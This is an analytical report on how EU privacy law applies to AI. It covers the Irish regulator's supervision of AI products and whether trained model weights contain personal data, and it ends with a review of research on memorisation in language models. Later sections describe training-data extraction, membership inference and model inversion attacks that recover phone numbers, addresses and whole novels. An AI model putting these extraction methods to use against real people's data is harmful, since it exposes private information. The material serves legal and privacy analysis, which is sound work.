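The main difficulty is that a conversation involves at least two people. Suppose a man chooses to connect an agent to his email account, and a friend has written to him about her cancer treatment. The friend probably doesn't know the agent exists, so she has no reason to look for an opt-out, and the company may have no way of contacting her. Her message also contains health data, which is special category data.

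The DPC took the unusually firm position that training on private communications "is not compliant with the GDPR". It has neither approved nor condemned Meta's training on public posts. It did not rule out training on special category data, but companies must fully comply with the GDPR to do so. Several companies have promised not to use such data, and talks on this and other issues continue.

### 180 products in five years

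The DPC engaged with companies on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, according to its announcement of its supervision report in September (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The products and services included language models, recommender systems, facial recognition, age checks and agents. Most engagements ended in recommendations. In May 2026 Cathal Ryan, a deputy commissioner, said that AI accounted for 25% of the DPC's dealings with controllers, and generative AI for 79% of those (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*).

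Transparency was the most frequent issue. *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that it came up in 72% of the supervision function's decisions, presumably meaning its recommendations and not formal rulings. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they thought legitimate. A company that uses AI to detect fraud, for example, may fear that fraudsters will evade the system once they know how it works. The DPC insisted that companies must inform people before processing their data and cannot remedy a failure to do so by informing them afterwards.

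The other main focus was how companies use legitimate interest to justify training. The DPC also reported improvements in the protection of children and in data minimisation, the rule that a controller should use no more personal data than it needs.

These numbers measure activity more than effect. A product counts towards the 180 whether the DPC obtained a new paragraph in a privacy notice or a delay of almost a year.

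### What an AI overseer would need

A full AI overseer would control which products enter the market, have access to the information needed to judge them, be able to stop a product, and have a remit covering the main harms. EU medicines regulators meet all four conditions. A company cannot sell a new drug until regulators have examined the trial data and authorised it, and they can later withdraw it.

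Privacy authorities can influence the launch of AI products but have no general control over it. The GDPR requires no licence for an AI model. Under Article 36, a controller must consult the authority in advance if its impact assessment finds a high risk that it cannot reduce. The authority then has eight weeks, or up to fourteen in complex cases, to give written advice. But the controller makes the assessment, so a company that considers its own safeguards sufficient need not consult the authority. Supervision by Ireland's DPC partly fills this gap. In 2025 the DPC had 352 supervision engagements directly with multinational technology companies, and the companies initiated 43% of them. That is a high rate for a voluntary system, but it is not a measure of how many products companies launched without contacting the DPC.

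The authorities are stronger on access to information, because they have powers to investigate. In practice they still depend heavily on what companies tell them. For most of an Irish inquiry, TikTok said that it did not store European users' data on servers in China, but in April 2025 it admitted that it had stored some there. The DPC's €530 million fine over TikTok's data transfers to China covered only remote access by staff there, so the DPC had to open a second inquiry into the storage. A company could similarly give an authority wrong information about the contents of a training set, and the error might be harder to detect.

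Privacy authorities most clearly have the power to stop a product, and Italy has used it against several services. An order to stop works less well against an open-weight model, because people who have downloaded it can keep running their copies. The authority must also be the one legally competent to act, as the annulment of Italy's fine against OpenAI showed.

Privacy regulators can deal with leaks of personal data, false statements about real people, sexualised images of them and the misuse of children's data. Their powers over other harms depend on whether personal data are involved and whether the danger comes from the use of those data.

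### Cases at the edge of the remit

Suppose a developer trains a model on scientific papers, and the model can give usable instructions for making a dangerous virus. The instructions contain no personal data, but the papers include their authors' names, so a privacy authority could investigate whether the developer had a legal basis for using the names and had informed the authors. If so, the authority would have no reason to stop the model, however dangerous it was. If not, it could order the developer to stop using the names, and the developer could then remove them and train an equally dangerous model.

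This case belongs to the AI Act, which imposes duties on systemic risk. The GDPR could support a wider role for privacy regulators, because an impact assessment must consider risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which include more than privacy, and the preamble mentions physical harm. But the risk has to result from the processing of personal data, and the names of virologists don't make the virus more dangerous.

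A privacy authority's remit can also cover some uses of a product feature but not others, as with Grok's image generation. When a user turns a photograph of a real girl into a sexualised image, the GDPR applies because the girl is identifiable. If the user asks for a similar image of a child who does not exist, the output does not relate to an identifiable person. Criminal law may prohibit that image, but a privacy authority would have to look for other personal data in the process, such as the photographs used in training.

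Data protection supervision of AI agents can also help prevent other kinds of harm. For example, requiring an agent to ask for confirmation before it acts may stop it from forwarding a private email to the wrong person, which would disclose personal data, and from wasting its user's money on the wrong flight. The safeguards that the DPC inspected in ChatGPT Agent also protect users from harms outside the DPC's remit.

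Privacy authorities regulate how AI companies use personal data and have an unusually strong power to stop products, but they do not oversee AI in general. Legislators could give them more of that role, and Ireland has begun to do so. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has functions under the AI Act, although Irish legislation on the related supervision and enforcement powers is still to come, according to the DPC's *What is the DPC’s role to regulate Artificial Intelligence?*.

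### Should privacy authorities have the role?

One argument for having privacy regulators oversee AI is that they already have powers to act and experience with the companies concerned. A counterargument is that this advantage has shrunk since August 2026, when the European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against model providers took effect. Privacy regulators have also not reached final decisions quickly with their existing powers. At the end of 2025, more than eight months after opening its first inquiry into Grok, the DPC was still collecting information.

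Independence is a better argument for having privacy regulators oversee AI. The GDPR forbids governments from instructing data protection authorities, but the AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also wants to promote a European AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States. An authority that can ignore such interests is better placed to stop a popular product.

Critics reply that a regulator independent of government may still be influenced by companies. Ireland's economy depends heavily on technology firms, and voluntary supervision works only while they cooperate. The DPC's record does not suggest simple deference, since it has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018 and does not keep the money. The concern is more serious for supervision than for inquiries because, under the one-stop shop, other authorities can challenge a draft Irish decision but not an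 Irish recommendation. The DPC does consult them, which helps, but they cannot outvote it on a recommendation.

The main argument against giving privacy authorities this role is their narrow mandate. An authority that looks at every AI system through data protection law may concentrate on notices and opt-outs and miss a more dangerous capability. Defenders answer that many of the harms people have already suffered from chatbots and image generators involve personal data, and that other regulators can cover the rest. That is a good reason to keep privacy authorities involved but not to put them in charge, because the virus example would still need a regulator that could act on the capability itself.

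Another objection is that regulators have limited resources. The DPC had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29.12 million. These cover every sector, from schools and hospitals to social media, so few staff can be available to examine AI models. The budget had grown by about €1 million in a year, or less than 4%, while new cases rose by 45% to 16,160.

An authority can make up for some of this by requiring companies to do the technical work, as the DPC did when it told Meta and LinkedIn to evaluate their own safeguards. The DPC also has a unit for regulatory technology. But someone at the authority has to be able to recognise a weak evaluation. A company could test its output filter with a hundred easy questions and report that the filter never failed. Without specialists who can design harder tests, the authority could not tell whether the filter worked.

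The last objection is that supervision happens out of public view. The December statement on private messages names no companies and does not publish their commitments, so outsiders cannot check whether a particular company is keeping them. Recommendations also create no precedent. The Cross-Border Data Forum distinguishes between improving particular practices, which the DPC has done, and formal enforcement, which clarifies the rules for the whole market.

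Defenders of supervision can answer that companies would be less willing to show unreleased products to a regulator that published everything, and that a formal inquiry into LinkedIn might have ended long after the training had finished. The DPC has published its general findings, and people who disagree with its approach can still go to court, as the German consumer organisation did.

That case also shows why confidentiality is a problem. The Cologne court noted that its assessment agreed with that of the DPC, which had not acted against Meta. An informal judgment thus helped support a ruling against the consumer organisation, which could not join the talks where that judgment was reached. The DPC, however, maintains that it never found the training compliant. It could publish its recommendations and the companies' follow-up reports after launch, with trade secrets removed, which would reduce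 the problem without exposing unreleased products.

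## When a trained model contains personal data

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a person can demand erasure from a model's weights only if the weights contain personal data about them. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that the weights of a language model never contain personal data. In December 2024 the EDPB disagreed, saying that a model trained on personal data can be anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data from it is insignificant.

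Information is anonymous if it does not relate to a person, or if the person it relates to is neither identified nor identifiable. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently. On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, someone can be identified without a name if they are the only person doing both.

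Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that the controller or someone else is reasonably likely to use, so a theoretical possibility of identification is not enough. According to the EU's Court of Justice, this can exclude means that are impossible in practice, prohibited by law, or require disproportionate time, cost and labour.

### The Hamburg argument: tokens

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a 2024 discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), covers only the language model, not the system around it. The paper accepts that training on personal data must comply with the GDPR and that a chatbot's replies can contain personal data. But it concludes that merely storing a model is not processing under the GDPR, and that the rights to access, rectification and erasure cannot apply to the model itself. The Danish authority had taken a similar view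 in October 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

HmbBfDI starts with how a model handles text. In the sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"), a typical tokeniser splits the name into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". These pieces also occur in unrelated words, such as "Mü" in "Mühe" ("effort"). The model has no entry for Mia Müller. It has only numbers that make "ller" more likely than "he" after "Mü" in certain contexts, which reflect a pattern in the German language rather than a fact about her.

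This argument is convincing for a pair of tokens, but a language model calculates its probabilities from the whole preceding passage. If the passage is "Anna Keller lives in" and the model gives "Graz" a probability close to 100%, anyone who runs the model can learn where she lives, although no single weight contains that information. Splitting her name into tokens does not prevent this, just as a printed name can identify someone even though its letters also occur in other words.

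In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB pointed out that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, because software may be able to recover that connection. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the authority of Baden-Württemberg, another German state, also considers that someone may be identifiable from numbers that encode data.

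HmbBfDI rejected a comparison with encryption because no key can restore a model's complete training data, as the right key can for an encrypted text. That is true, but the GDPR does not require complete recovery. A model that reproduced one training page in a million would still disclose any personal data on that page.

### Patterns and individuals

HmbBfDI mainly argues that training turns texts into general patterns and loses the reference to individuals. It compared weights with the kinds of information the Court of Justice had treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each refers to a particular person or something that belongs to them. HmbBfDI found no such targeted link in tokens or in the relationships between them. Under this argument, if the weights do not relate to anyone, it doesn't matter how easily someone could identify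 a person.

Developers want models to generalise. From a sentence about Anna Keller, a model may learn mostly grammar and that people live in Graz. But it may not have generalised from every sentence it saw. The EDPB considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, in a mathematical form that differs from the original text but still allows someone to recover it. This is called memorisation, and experiments are needed to find out how often it happens.

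The draft guidelines contain a method for telling whether a model's answer about a person comes from that person's data or from general knowledge. A developer trains one model on the full training data and another on the same data without anything about Anna Keller, then asks both where she lives. If both give "Graz" the same probability, the answer comes from general knowledge, such as the size of the city. If only the model trained on the full data gives "Graz", the answer depends on her data, and the weights relate to her.

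The EDPB proposes this comparison for any supposedly anonymous data when nobody can trace how an inference came about, as is usual with neural networks. It also gives a simpler example of an inference that does not make the original statement personal data. Someone who reads "Green is a popular colour" may infer that Connor likes green. The inference is personal data about Connor, but the statement is not, because it is based on information about people in general.

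The Hamburg argument is therefore right about most of what a model learns, but it fails as a rule for all language models because it depends on none of them retaining anything specific about anyone.

### Extraction as an attack

HmbBfDI acknowledged that fine-tuned models had sometimes reproduced training data. It doubted that this proves the models store the data, since a model can produce a true statement by coincidence. It also argued that recovering training data from a model usually takes a deliberate attack that the law may disregard.

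Such an attack requires expertise. Attackers also need the original training data, which developers rarely publish, to check whether the output was copied from that data. One research team reported costs of only $200, but HmbBfDI replied that this covered only the 25 million queries, not the researchers' time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. Deliberately overcoming a developer's safeguards might also be illegal in Germany.

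However, the EDPB notes that users can obtain personal data accidentally in an ordinary conversation, which is neither illegal nor expensive. The developer, which is the company most likely to receive an erasure request, also has the training data and can lawfully test its own model, so the obstacles HmbBfDI describes hardly apply to it.

An illegal method of identifying people may still have to be considered. The draft guidelines assume that people obey the law, but evidence can rebut this assumption, for example by showing that nobody enforces a prohibition or that people have broken it in comparable situations. The EDPB also expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people, so an estimate of effort from 2024 may be too high today.

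HmbBfDI has a stronger point about verification. In an example from the draft guidelines, someone infers the salaries of all employees in a large organisation but gets only one right with significant confidence and cannot tell which, so this is not effective identification. Similarly, a stranger who obtains ten possible addresses for Anna Keller has learned little if they can't tell which is correct. But a friend might recognise the right one, and even a stranger might have little doubt about an address that the model gives every time.

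HmbBfDI also set aside two other kinds of attack because it considered that neither shows whether the model itself stores data. In membership inference, an attacker estimates whether a record was in the training data. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's responses to infer characteristics of the training data. The EDPB, however, cites *Algorithms that remember* (2018), a paper by Veale, Binns and Edwards on model inversion and data protection law, among research showing that means reasonably likely to be used can extract personal data from some models.

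The disagreement is partly about what has to be shown to establish that a model contains personal data. HmbBfDI asks whether a record is stored, but the legal definition of personal data covers any information relating to an identifiable person. If a developer trained a model only on the records of HIV patients, someone who discovered that Anna Keller's record was among them would learn about her health without extracting any of its text.

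### The EDPB's test

The EDPB told the Irish authority that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case. Under its test, a model is anonymous only if both of these likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data the developer used in training:

1. **Direct extraction:** the likelihood that someone extracts personal data about that person from the model itself, including by probabilistic methods.
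2. **Queries:** the likelihood that someone obtains such data by querying the model, intentionally or not.

The assessment must consider all means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use, as well as unintended reuse or disclosure of the model. Relevant factors include the training data and procedure, the context in which the model is released, other available information, cost and time, and current and future technology.

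The EDPB gives no numerical threshold for an "insignificant" risk. The risk need not be zero, but a low average risk is not enough. Suppose the training data describe 100 million people, and a model reveals private details about 1,000 of them to anyone who asks. The average risk is one in 100,000, but disclosure is almost certain for those 1,000 people, so the model fails the test.

The draft guidelines also apply the GDPR to an entire dataset that mixes anonymous and personal data if the two are not handled separately. Applied to a model, this rule would bring all the weights under the GDPR, because a developer cannot store or use the weights that encode those 1,000 people's details separately from the rest.

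Output filters can reduce the likelihood that a chatbot will give out personal data such as an address, but not the likelihood that someone with a copy of the weights will extract it by running the model without the filter. The context also affects how much testing an authority expects. A model that only a company's employees can use may need to withstand fewer kinds of attack than one that anyone can download.

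The EDPB lists evidence that a company can offer to show that its model is anonymous:

| Area | Evidence an authority may consider |
|---|---|
| Sources | Selection criteria, and the exclusion of unsuitable sources |
| Data preparation | Use of anonymous or pseudonymised data, minimisation, and filters that remove irrelevant personal data |
| Training method | Techniques against overfitting, and privacy-preserving methods such as differential privacy, which limits how much one record can affect the result |
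| Outputs | Measures that make it less likely for queries to return training data |
| Analysis | Internal or external audits, code reviews, and theoretical analysis of the safeguards |
| Attack tests | Tests for membership and attribute inference, exfiltration, verbatim reproduction, model inversion and reconstruction |
| Documentation | Impact assessments, advice from the data protection officer, threat models, the ratio of training data to parameters, test results, and information for companies that deploy the model |

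None of these items is conclusive. Passing a test is evidence only that a model resists the attacks tested, so a model that passed every known test in 2024 may fail against a newer method. The ratio of data to parameters is also weak evidence on its own, because even a model with far fewer parameters than training tokens has ample room to store a few sentences about Anna Keller.

If an authority cannot confirm from the company's documentation that effective measures are in place, it can find that the company has breached its duty of accountability. That finding does not establish that the weights contain data about any particular person.

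### Relative identifiability after EDPS v SRB

In September 2025 the Court of Justice clarified that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The case followed the 2017 failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with codes in place of names. The people concerned complained that the SRB had not told them it would share their comments with Deloitte.

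The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release on the ruling, sets out three findings:

- Personal opinions relate to the people who express them, without any further examination of their content, purpose or effect.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data in all cases and for everyone. Pseudonymisation may prevent a recipient from identifying the people concerned, and then the data are not personal for that recipient.
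- The duty to inform people about recipients depends on the position of the organisation that collects the data, at the time it collects them. The SRB therefore had this duty even if Deloitte could identify nobody.

Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, reads the judgment as support for assessing identifiability separately for each organisation. The digital rights group EDRi disagrees in *When data relate to us*, arguing that the ruling does not narrow the concept of personal data and that pseudonymised data remain personal because re-identification is possible. EDRi is right that the Court took a broad view of when information relates to someone, but EDRi's conclusion about pseudonymised data is hard to reconcile with the Court's second finding.

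For AI developers, the ruling first affects training data. Lewis Silkin's *It's nothing personal* (2025) suggests that some pseudonymised data may fall outside the GDPR, which matters to companies that want to train on it. The ruling affects trained weights less directly, because a model can contain both a name and a fact about the person named.

### Singling out, linking and inferring

The EDPB included this relative approach in its draft guidelines of July 2026. Its opinion on AI models had told authorities to use the criteria in a 2014 opinion, which the draft guidelines update. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Legislators could also change the definition of personal data, a concept discussed in talks on amending the GDPR (SKW Schwarz, 2026).

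The guidelines set three criteria. Data that meet all of them are anonymous:

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contain no unique combination of characteristics that relates to a single person. A table with one 93-year-old dentist in a village would fail.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match the data with other information about the same person. The EDPB considers this likely if the information is not recorded elsewhere and does not correlate with similar information about that person.
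- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data. The conclusion must concern one identifiable person, be liable to affect their rights or interests, and depend on the data in question and not on general knowledge.

If data fail one of the criteria, the organisation must examine whether the failure allows someone to identify a person. The data are not automatically personal. For example, a table might contain a unique combination of temperature readings that nobody can connect to a patient.

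Inference is the most important criterion for language models, which usually contain no separate records. The EDPB mentions prompting a model with what the user already knows about someone to obtain new information about that person. If the answer is specific and meaningful, the model fails the criterion.

A bank's model can be free of personal data even if it produces very personal conclusions about new customers. Suppose the model learned from old loans that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and the bank uses it to assess an applicant who was not in the training data. The prediction is personal data about the applicant, but it does not show that the model contains personal data about them or any earlier borrower.

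### Personal data for the developer, anonymous for a user

The same weights can therefore be personal data for a developer and anonymous for a user, at least in principle. Suppose a model trained on hospital records, with codes in place of names, reproduces the record of patient 4711. The hospital can look up who that is, but an independent company that uses the model may have no way to find out, unless the illness is rare or the record contains other revealing details.

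This resembles the SRB case, in which the agency held the key to re-identification, as Lewis Silkin points out. It is less like a language model trained on web pages, where the key and the data are not separate. If such a model completes "Anna Keller lives in" with the right town, a company that downloads the weights can tell whom the answer concerns without a separate key.

Someone who uses a chatbot through a website does not have the model's weights. The EDPB considers it unnecessary to assess whether data are anonymous for someone who has no access to them and is unlikely to receive them. The replies on the user's screen can still be personal data. *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, argues that whether a model contains personal data depends on the people who write the prompts and see the output. This makes sense for a user but could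 understate what the developer can find out.

Whether the data in a model are personal for other companies depends on their role. If a cloud provider only runs the model on the developer's behalf, data that are personal for the developer are personal for the provider too. If a business downloads a model for its own purposes, the question is judged from that business's perspective, but it can't rely on its lack of expertise if it could easily hire a specialist to extract the data.

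Under the draft guidelines, data indirectly become personal for an organisation too if it is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who may be able to identify people by reasonable means. Anyone, including researchers and criminals, can download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer could therefore hardly argue that the weights are anonymous merely because it has deleted the training data and can no longer check the model's answers itself.

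The relative approach may therefore free a company that uses a model from erasure duties concerning the weights, but it does not free a developer who can still identify the people in them.

### Two copyright rulings on what weights contain

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London considered whether a model's weights contain copies of the works used to train it. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA, a German music royalty society, in its case against OpenAI. One week earlier, the High Court in London had rejected a similar claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion.

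The Munich court found that the disputed song lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in OpenAI's models (translation by Taylor Wessing, 2025). Users had not needed deceptive prompts to obtain them. The court did not decide how memorisation works in detail. According to Hogan Lovells, the court considered it irrelevant that the models store the lyrics as probability values rather than as a plain copy. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a finding that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were often close to 100%.

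A model that reliably reproduces a text as long as a song lyric must have retained it, because even a small drop in the probability of each token makes the complete text much less likely. If a model gives each correct token in a 200-token lyric a probability of 99.9%, it will produce the complete text about 82% of the time. At 99% the figure falls to 13%, and at 50% the model would practically never produce it.

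According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, the court applied an exception for text and data mining to the preparation of training material but not to the training of the model itself, so the exception did not help OpenAI.

In London the judge held that the weights of Stable Diffusion "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI*). She described the weights as purely the product of patterns and features learned in training. The London and Munich courts had different evidence, so their rulings conflict less directly than they seem to. According to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal*, Getty never asserted that the model contained copies of its pictures and offered no evidence of memorisation. It had also dropped its claim about the training itself, because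 it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

Both losing sides pursued appeals. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) reported after a further ruling in July that OpenAI's case was before the Munich Court of Appeals. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025 (Tobitt, 2025). It argues that an "infringing copy" need not be an actual copy. It does not appear to dispute that the model contains none of its pictures, so the appeal may not address that factual question.

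The same Munich court's July ruling concerned GEMA's claim against Suno, an AI music service. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that the court again found memorisation. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some information but still hold a recognisable picture or song. The Suno ruling is not final either.

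The Munich decisions weaken Hamburg's argument about tokens, because they treat a text as present in a model even when it is stored only as probabilities. But they do not decide when weights contain personal data, because they concern copyright, which protects an author's expression, while data protection law covers facts about people in any wording. A model that paraphrases a web page about Anna Keller's illness may disclose her health data without infringing anyone's copyright.

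Proof that a model memorised a famous song does not show that it memorised an obscure fact. Song lyrics appear on many websites, so a model has many chances to memorise them, and they are long enough that it is unlikely to produce them by accident. A town or birth year may be a single token that a model can guess. The London ruling offers no more guidance, since the court had no evidence of memorisation to assess and did not apply the GDPR's test of reasonably likely means.

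### A cloned voice, a birth date and a name on one page

The easiest case to decide is a model that a developer fine-tunes on recordings of one person to imitate their voice. The EDPB gives this as an example of a model that cannot be anonymous, because its purpose is to make information about that person available. Hamburg's argument does not apply here because it concerns only language models. For a general speech model trained on thousands of voices, an authority would have to test whether anyone could recover a particular speaker's voice from it.

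A harder case is a language model that, without web search, gives a celebrity's correct birth date whenever someone asks. The date is personal data even though it is public, and users can obtain it without an attack, so the model fails the EDPB's test on queries. Under the draft guidelines, general knowledge does not count as a meaningful inference, and a developer might argue that the date qualifies as general knowledge. But the EDPB's examples of general knowledge are facts about people in general. A model trained without any text about the celebrity could only guess the date, which shows that the answer depends on data about them.

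On this reading, almost every large chatbot's model contains personal data, because almost all of them can produce celebrities' birth dates. That would make the Hamburg position untenable in practice and bring the weights of general-purpose models under the GDPR. Celebrities still might not be able to have those dates erased, because the exception for freedom of expression and information could apply.

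Suppose one sentence in the training data gives Graz as the home town of Anna Keller, a private person. When the model is asked where she lives, it gives "Graz" a probability of 4%. Without that sentence, the probability would have been 3%, because Graz is a large city and some people called Keller live there. Nobody could rely on such an answer, so it is hard to call this an effective identification. If the sentence had instead raised the probability from 3% to 90%, the model would have retained the fact about her.

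If the model falsely replies "Vienna" and presents it as a fact, the reply is inaccurate personal data about her. The EDPB's 2024 opinion expressly includes inaccurate, statistically inferred data in what someone may obtain from a model. Read literally, its test could treat a model as containing personal data merely because it invents something about a person who was in the training data. The comparison in the draft guidelines is narrower because it excludes inventions that would have been equally likely without her data. This comparison is the better way to decide what the weights contain, and she can still object to the false reply itself.

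Anna Keller's case also shows why an authority has to ask both whether a model contains any personal data and whether it contains hers. A model may contain personal data because it has retained a celebrity's birth date, yet have retained nothing about her. To find out exactly whether it has retained her data, the developer would have to train another model without her sentence and compare the two, perhaps several times, because training involves random choices. That is too expensive to do for every request, so developers and authorities have to estimate what a model has memorised by testing the one they have.

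## How much models memorise and how it is measured

Researchers have recovered phone numbers, email addresses and almost an entire novel from language models, but most training text leaves too little trace for anyone to recover it. Whether a text can be recovered depends largely on the size of the model, how often the text appears in the training data and how hard someone tries to extract it. A model's average rate of memorisation is therefore a poor guide to whether any one person's data can be recovered.

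### Memorisation, inference and invention

A model's reply can include details about a person for several reasons, and each must be tested for differently. The examples below involve Anna Keller, whose name and address are listed on a choir's website.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memorisation | The weights encode a training text so that someone can recover it word for word | The model has retained Anna Keller's line in the choir's list |
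| Accidental regurgitation | The model reproduces memorised text for a user who was not looking for it | A user asks for a sample list of members and gets her real address |
| Extraction | Someone recovers training text on purpose | A researcher enters the lines above hers, and the model continues with her address |
| Membership inference | Someone who has a record estimates whether it was in the training data | A researcher with a copy of the list concludes from the model's probabilities that the developer trained on it |
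| Inference of new facts | The model derives something that no training text states | From her posts about night shifts and patients, the model concludes that she is a nurse |
| Invention | The model produces a claim with no basis in the data | The model credits her with a novel that does not exist |

*The Files are in the Computer* (2024), an essay by Cooper and Grimmelmann on copyright, describes regurgitation as a symptom of memorisation. A model can memorise a text without regurgitating it, either because nobody has entered the right prompt or because an output filter blocks the reply.

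Some researchers avoid saying that a model "contains" its training data. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) notes that models hold no bit-by-bit copies, and counts an example as memorised if someone can induce the model to generate a very close copy. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) argues that extractable text must be encoded in the weights, since it could not come from anywhere else. The two statements are compatible, and A. Feder Cooper is an author of both papers. The EDPB's test concerns the likelihood of obtaining the data, so it does not depend on the word "contains".

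### How an extraction test works

The standard test requires a copy of the training text and has three steps:

1. The tester takes a passage from the training data and splits it, usually into a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens each.
2. The tester enters the prefix as a prompt, and the model generates 50 more tokens.
3. The tester compares these tokens with the suffix. An exact match counts as an extraction.

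In the simplest version of the test, the software always picks the most probable next token. The model then gives the same reply every time, so one attempt is enough. Hayes and colleagues found that this version misses passages that a user could easily obtain. In one example, the most probable token was correct 36 times in a row, but the correct 37th token ranked second, and the rest of the reply diverged from the passage. Chatbots often choose tokens at random according to their probabilities instead, and the model would then produce the complete passage 16.2% of the time, or about once in six attempts.

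An alternative, probabilistic extraction, measures how many attempts someone would need to extract a given suffix. The probability of a suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a tester who can see those probabilities can calculate it in one pass, without generating any replies.

Suppose the model reproduces Anna Keller's line with a probability of 0.001 per sample. One sample then fails with a probability of 0.999, and n independent samples all fail with a probability of 0.999ⁿ. For a 90% chance of seeing the line at least once, this must be no more than 0.1:

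n ≥ log(0.1) / log(0.999) ≈ 2,301.4

If a model has a 0.001 probability of producing a particular line in each sample, it takes 2,302 samples to have a 90% chance of producing it at least once. After 1,000 samples the chance is only about 63%, although the line appears once per 1,000 samples on average. If the probability per sample were 0.01, 230 samples would be enough.

The measured rate of memorisation can differ several-fold depending on the test. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open research models, on 10,000 examples from the emails of the energy company Enron, which were in its training data. With a single attempt that always chose the most probable next token, they extracted 1.3% of the examples from a model with 2.8 billion parameters. With random sampling and enough attempts, they extracted 9.04%. For a model with 12 billion parameters, the rate rose from 3.07%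 to 16.07%. The single-attempt test can also overstate the risk from someone who samples randomly only a few times, because the memorised text may not appear in those attempts.

With enough attempts, a model might also produce a text by chance, so the researchers ran the same test on emails that were not in the training data. Even with 500,000 attempts per email, only 0.3% of these emails had at least a 90% chance of being produced, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

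Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a stranger can't tell which of a model's answers is right. This argument is less convincing for phone and credit card numbers because, as Hayes and colleagues point out, people can check them by other means. For example, someone with ten possible phone numbers for Anna Keller can call them all.

Tests for exact matches undercount memorised text because they miss copies with small changes in spelling or punctuation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that this undercount grows with model size. Even a test that allows small changes could miss a sentence that discloses Anna Keller's address in entirely different words.

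### What researchers have extracted

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that memorised text can be extracted from a model without a copy of its training data. They generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and looked for those to which it gave a suspiciously high probability, for example compared with a smaller model. They searched the web for the text of 1,800 of these passages, and OpenAI helped check them against the training data. Of the 604 passages confirmed as memorised, 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. One passage gave a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

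The 604 passages make up only 0.1% of those generated, but the team inspected so few that the real share is probably higher. Carlini and colleagues also found memorised text without an attack, in one of 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published from GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. GPT-2 also reproduced material that had since disappeared from the web, so taking down a page after training does not remove it from the model.

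Some of the output mixed memorised text with invented details. GPT-2 generated a news article about the real murder of a woman in 2013 but named a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the murderer. A search for exact copies could find the memorised part of such an article but would not show that the accusation was false.

The same study examined the effects of size and repetition using web addresses that occurred different numbers of times on one page of the training data. The largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every address that occurred at least 33 times. The smallest, with about 120 million parameters, reproduced none without a further hint. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that memorisation increases log-linearly with model size, the number of copies and prompt length, so each further tenfold increase in one factor adds roughly the same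 number of percentage points to the share of text that testers can extract. The effect of size also appeared in other model families, but the effect of copies was less regular there.

How much memorised text a model reproduces depends on the wording of the prompt as well as its length. GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of pi, but produced 799 when the prompt was "pi is 3.14159". If a developer tries a few short questions about Anna Keller and finds nothing, that is therefore very weak evidence that the model has not memorised her data.

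Models are also more likely to memorise rare or unique sequences, according to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026). Phone numbers and unusual names are often such sequences.

### Books in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, giving the model 50 tokens and testing how likely it was to produce the next 50. The table shows how much of two novels consists of passages that a model has at least a 1% chance of reproducing.

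| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Researchers obtained a nearly perfect copy of an entire Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, by entering only the book's first few words. Yet the model had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. A developer could therefore truthfully report a low average even if the model had memorised some books almost completely.

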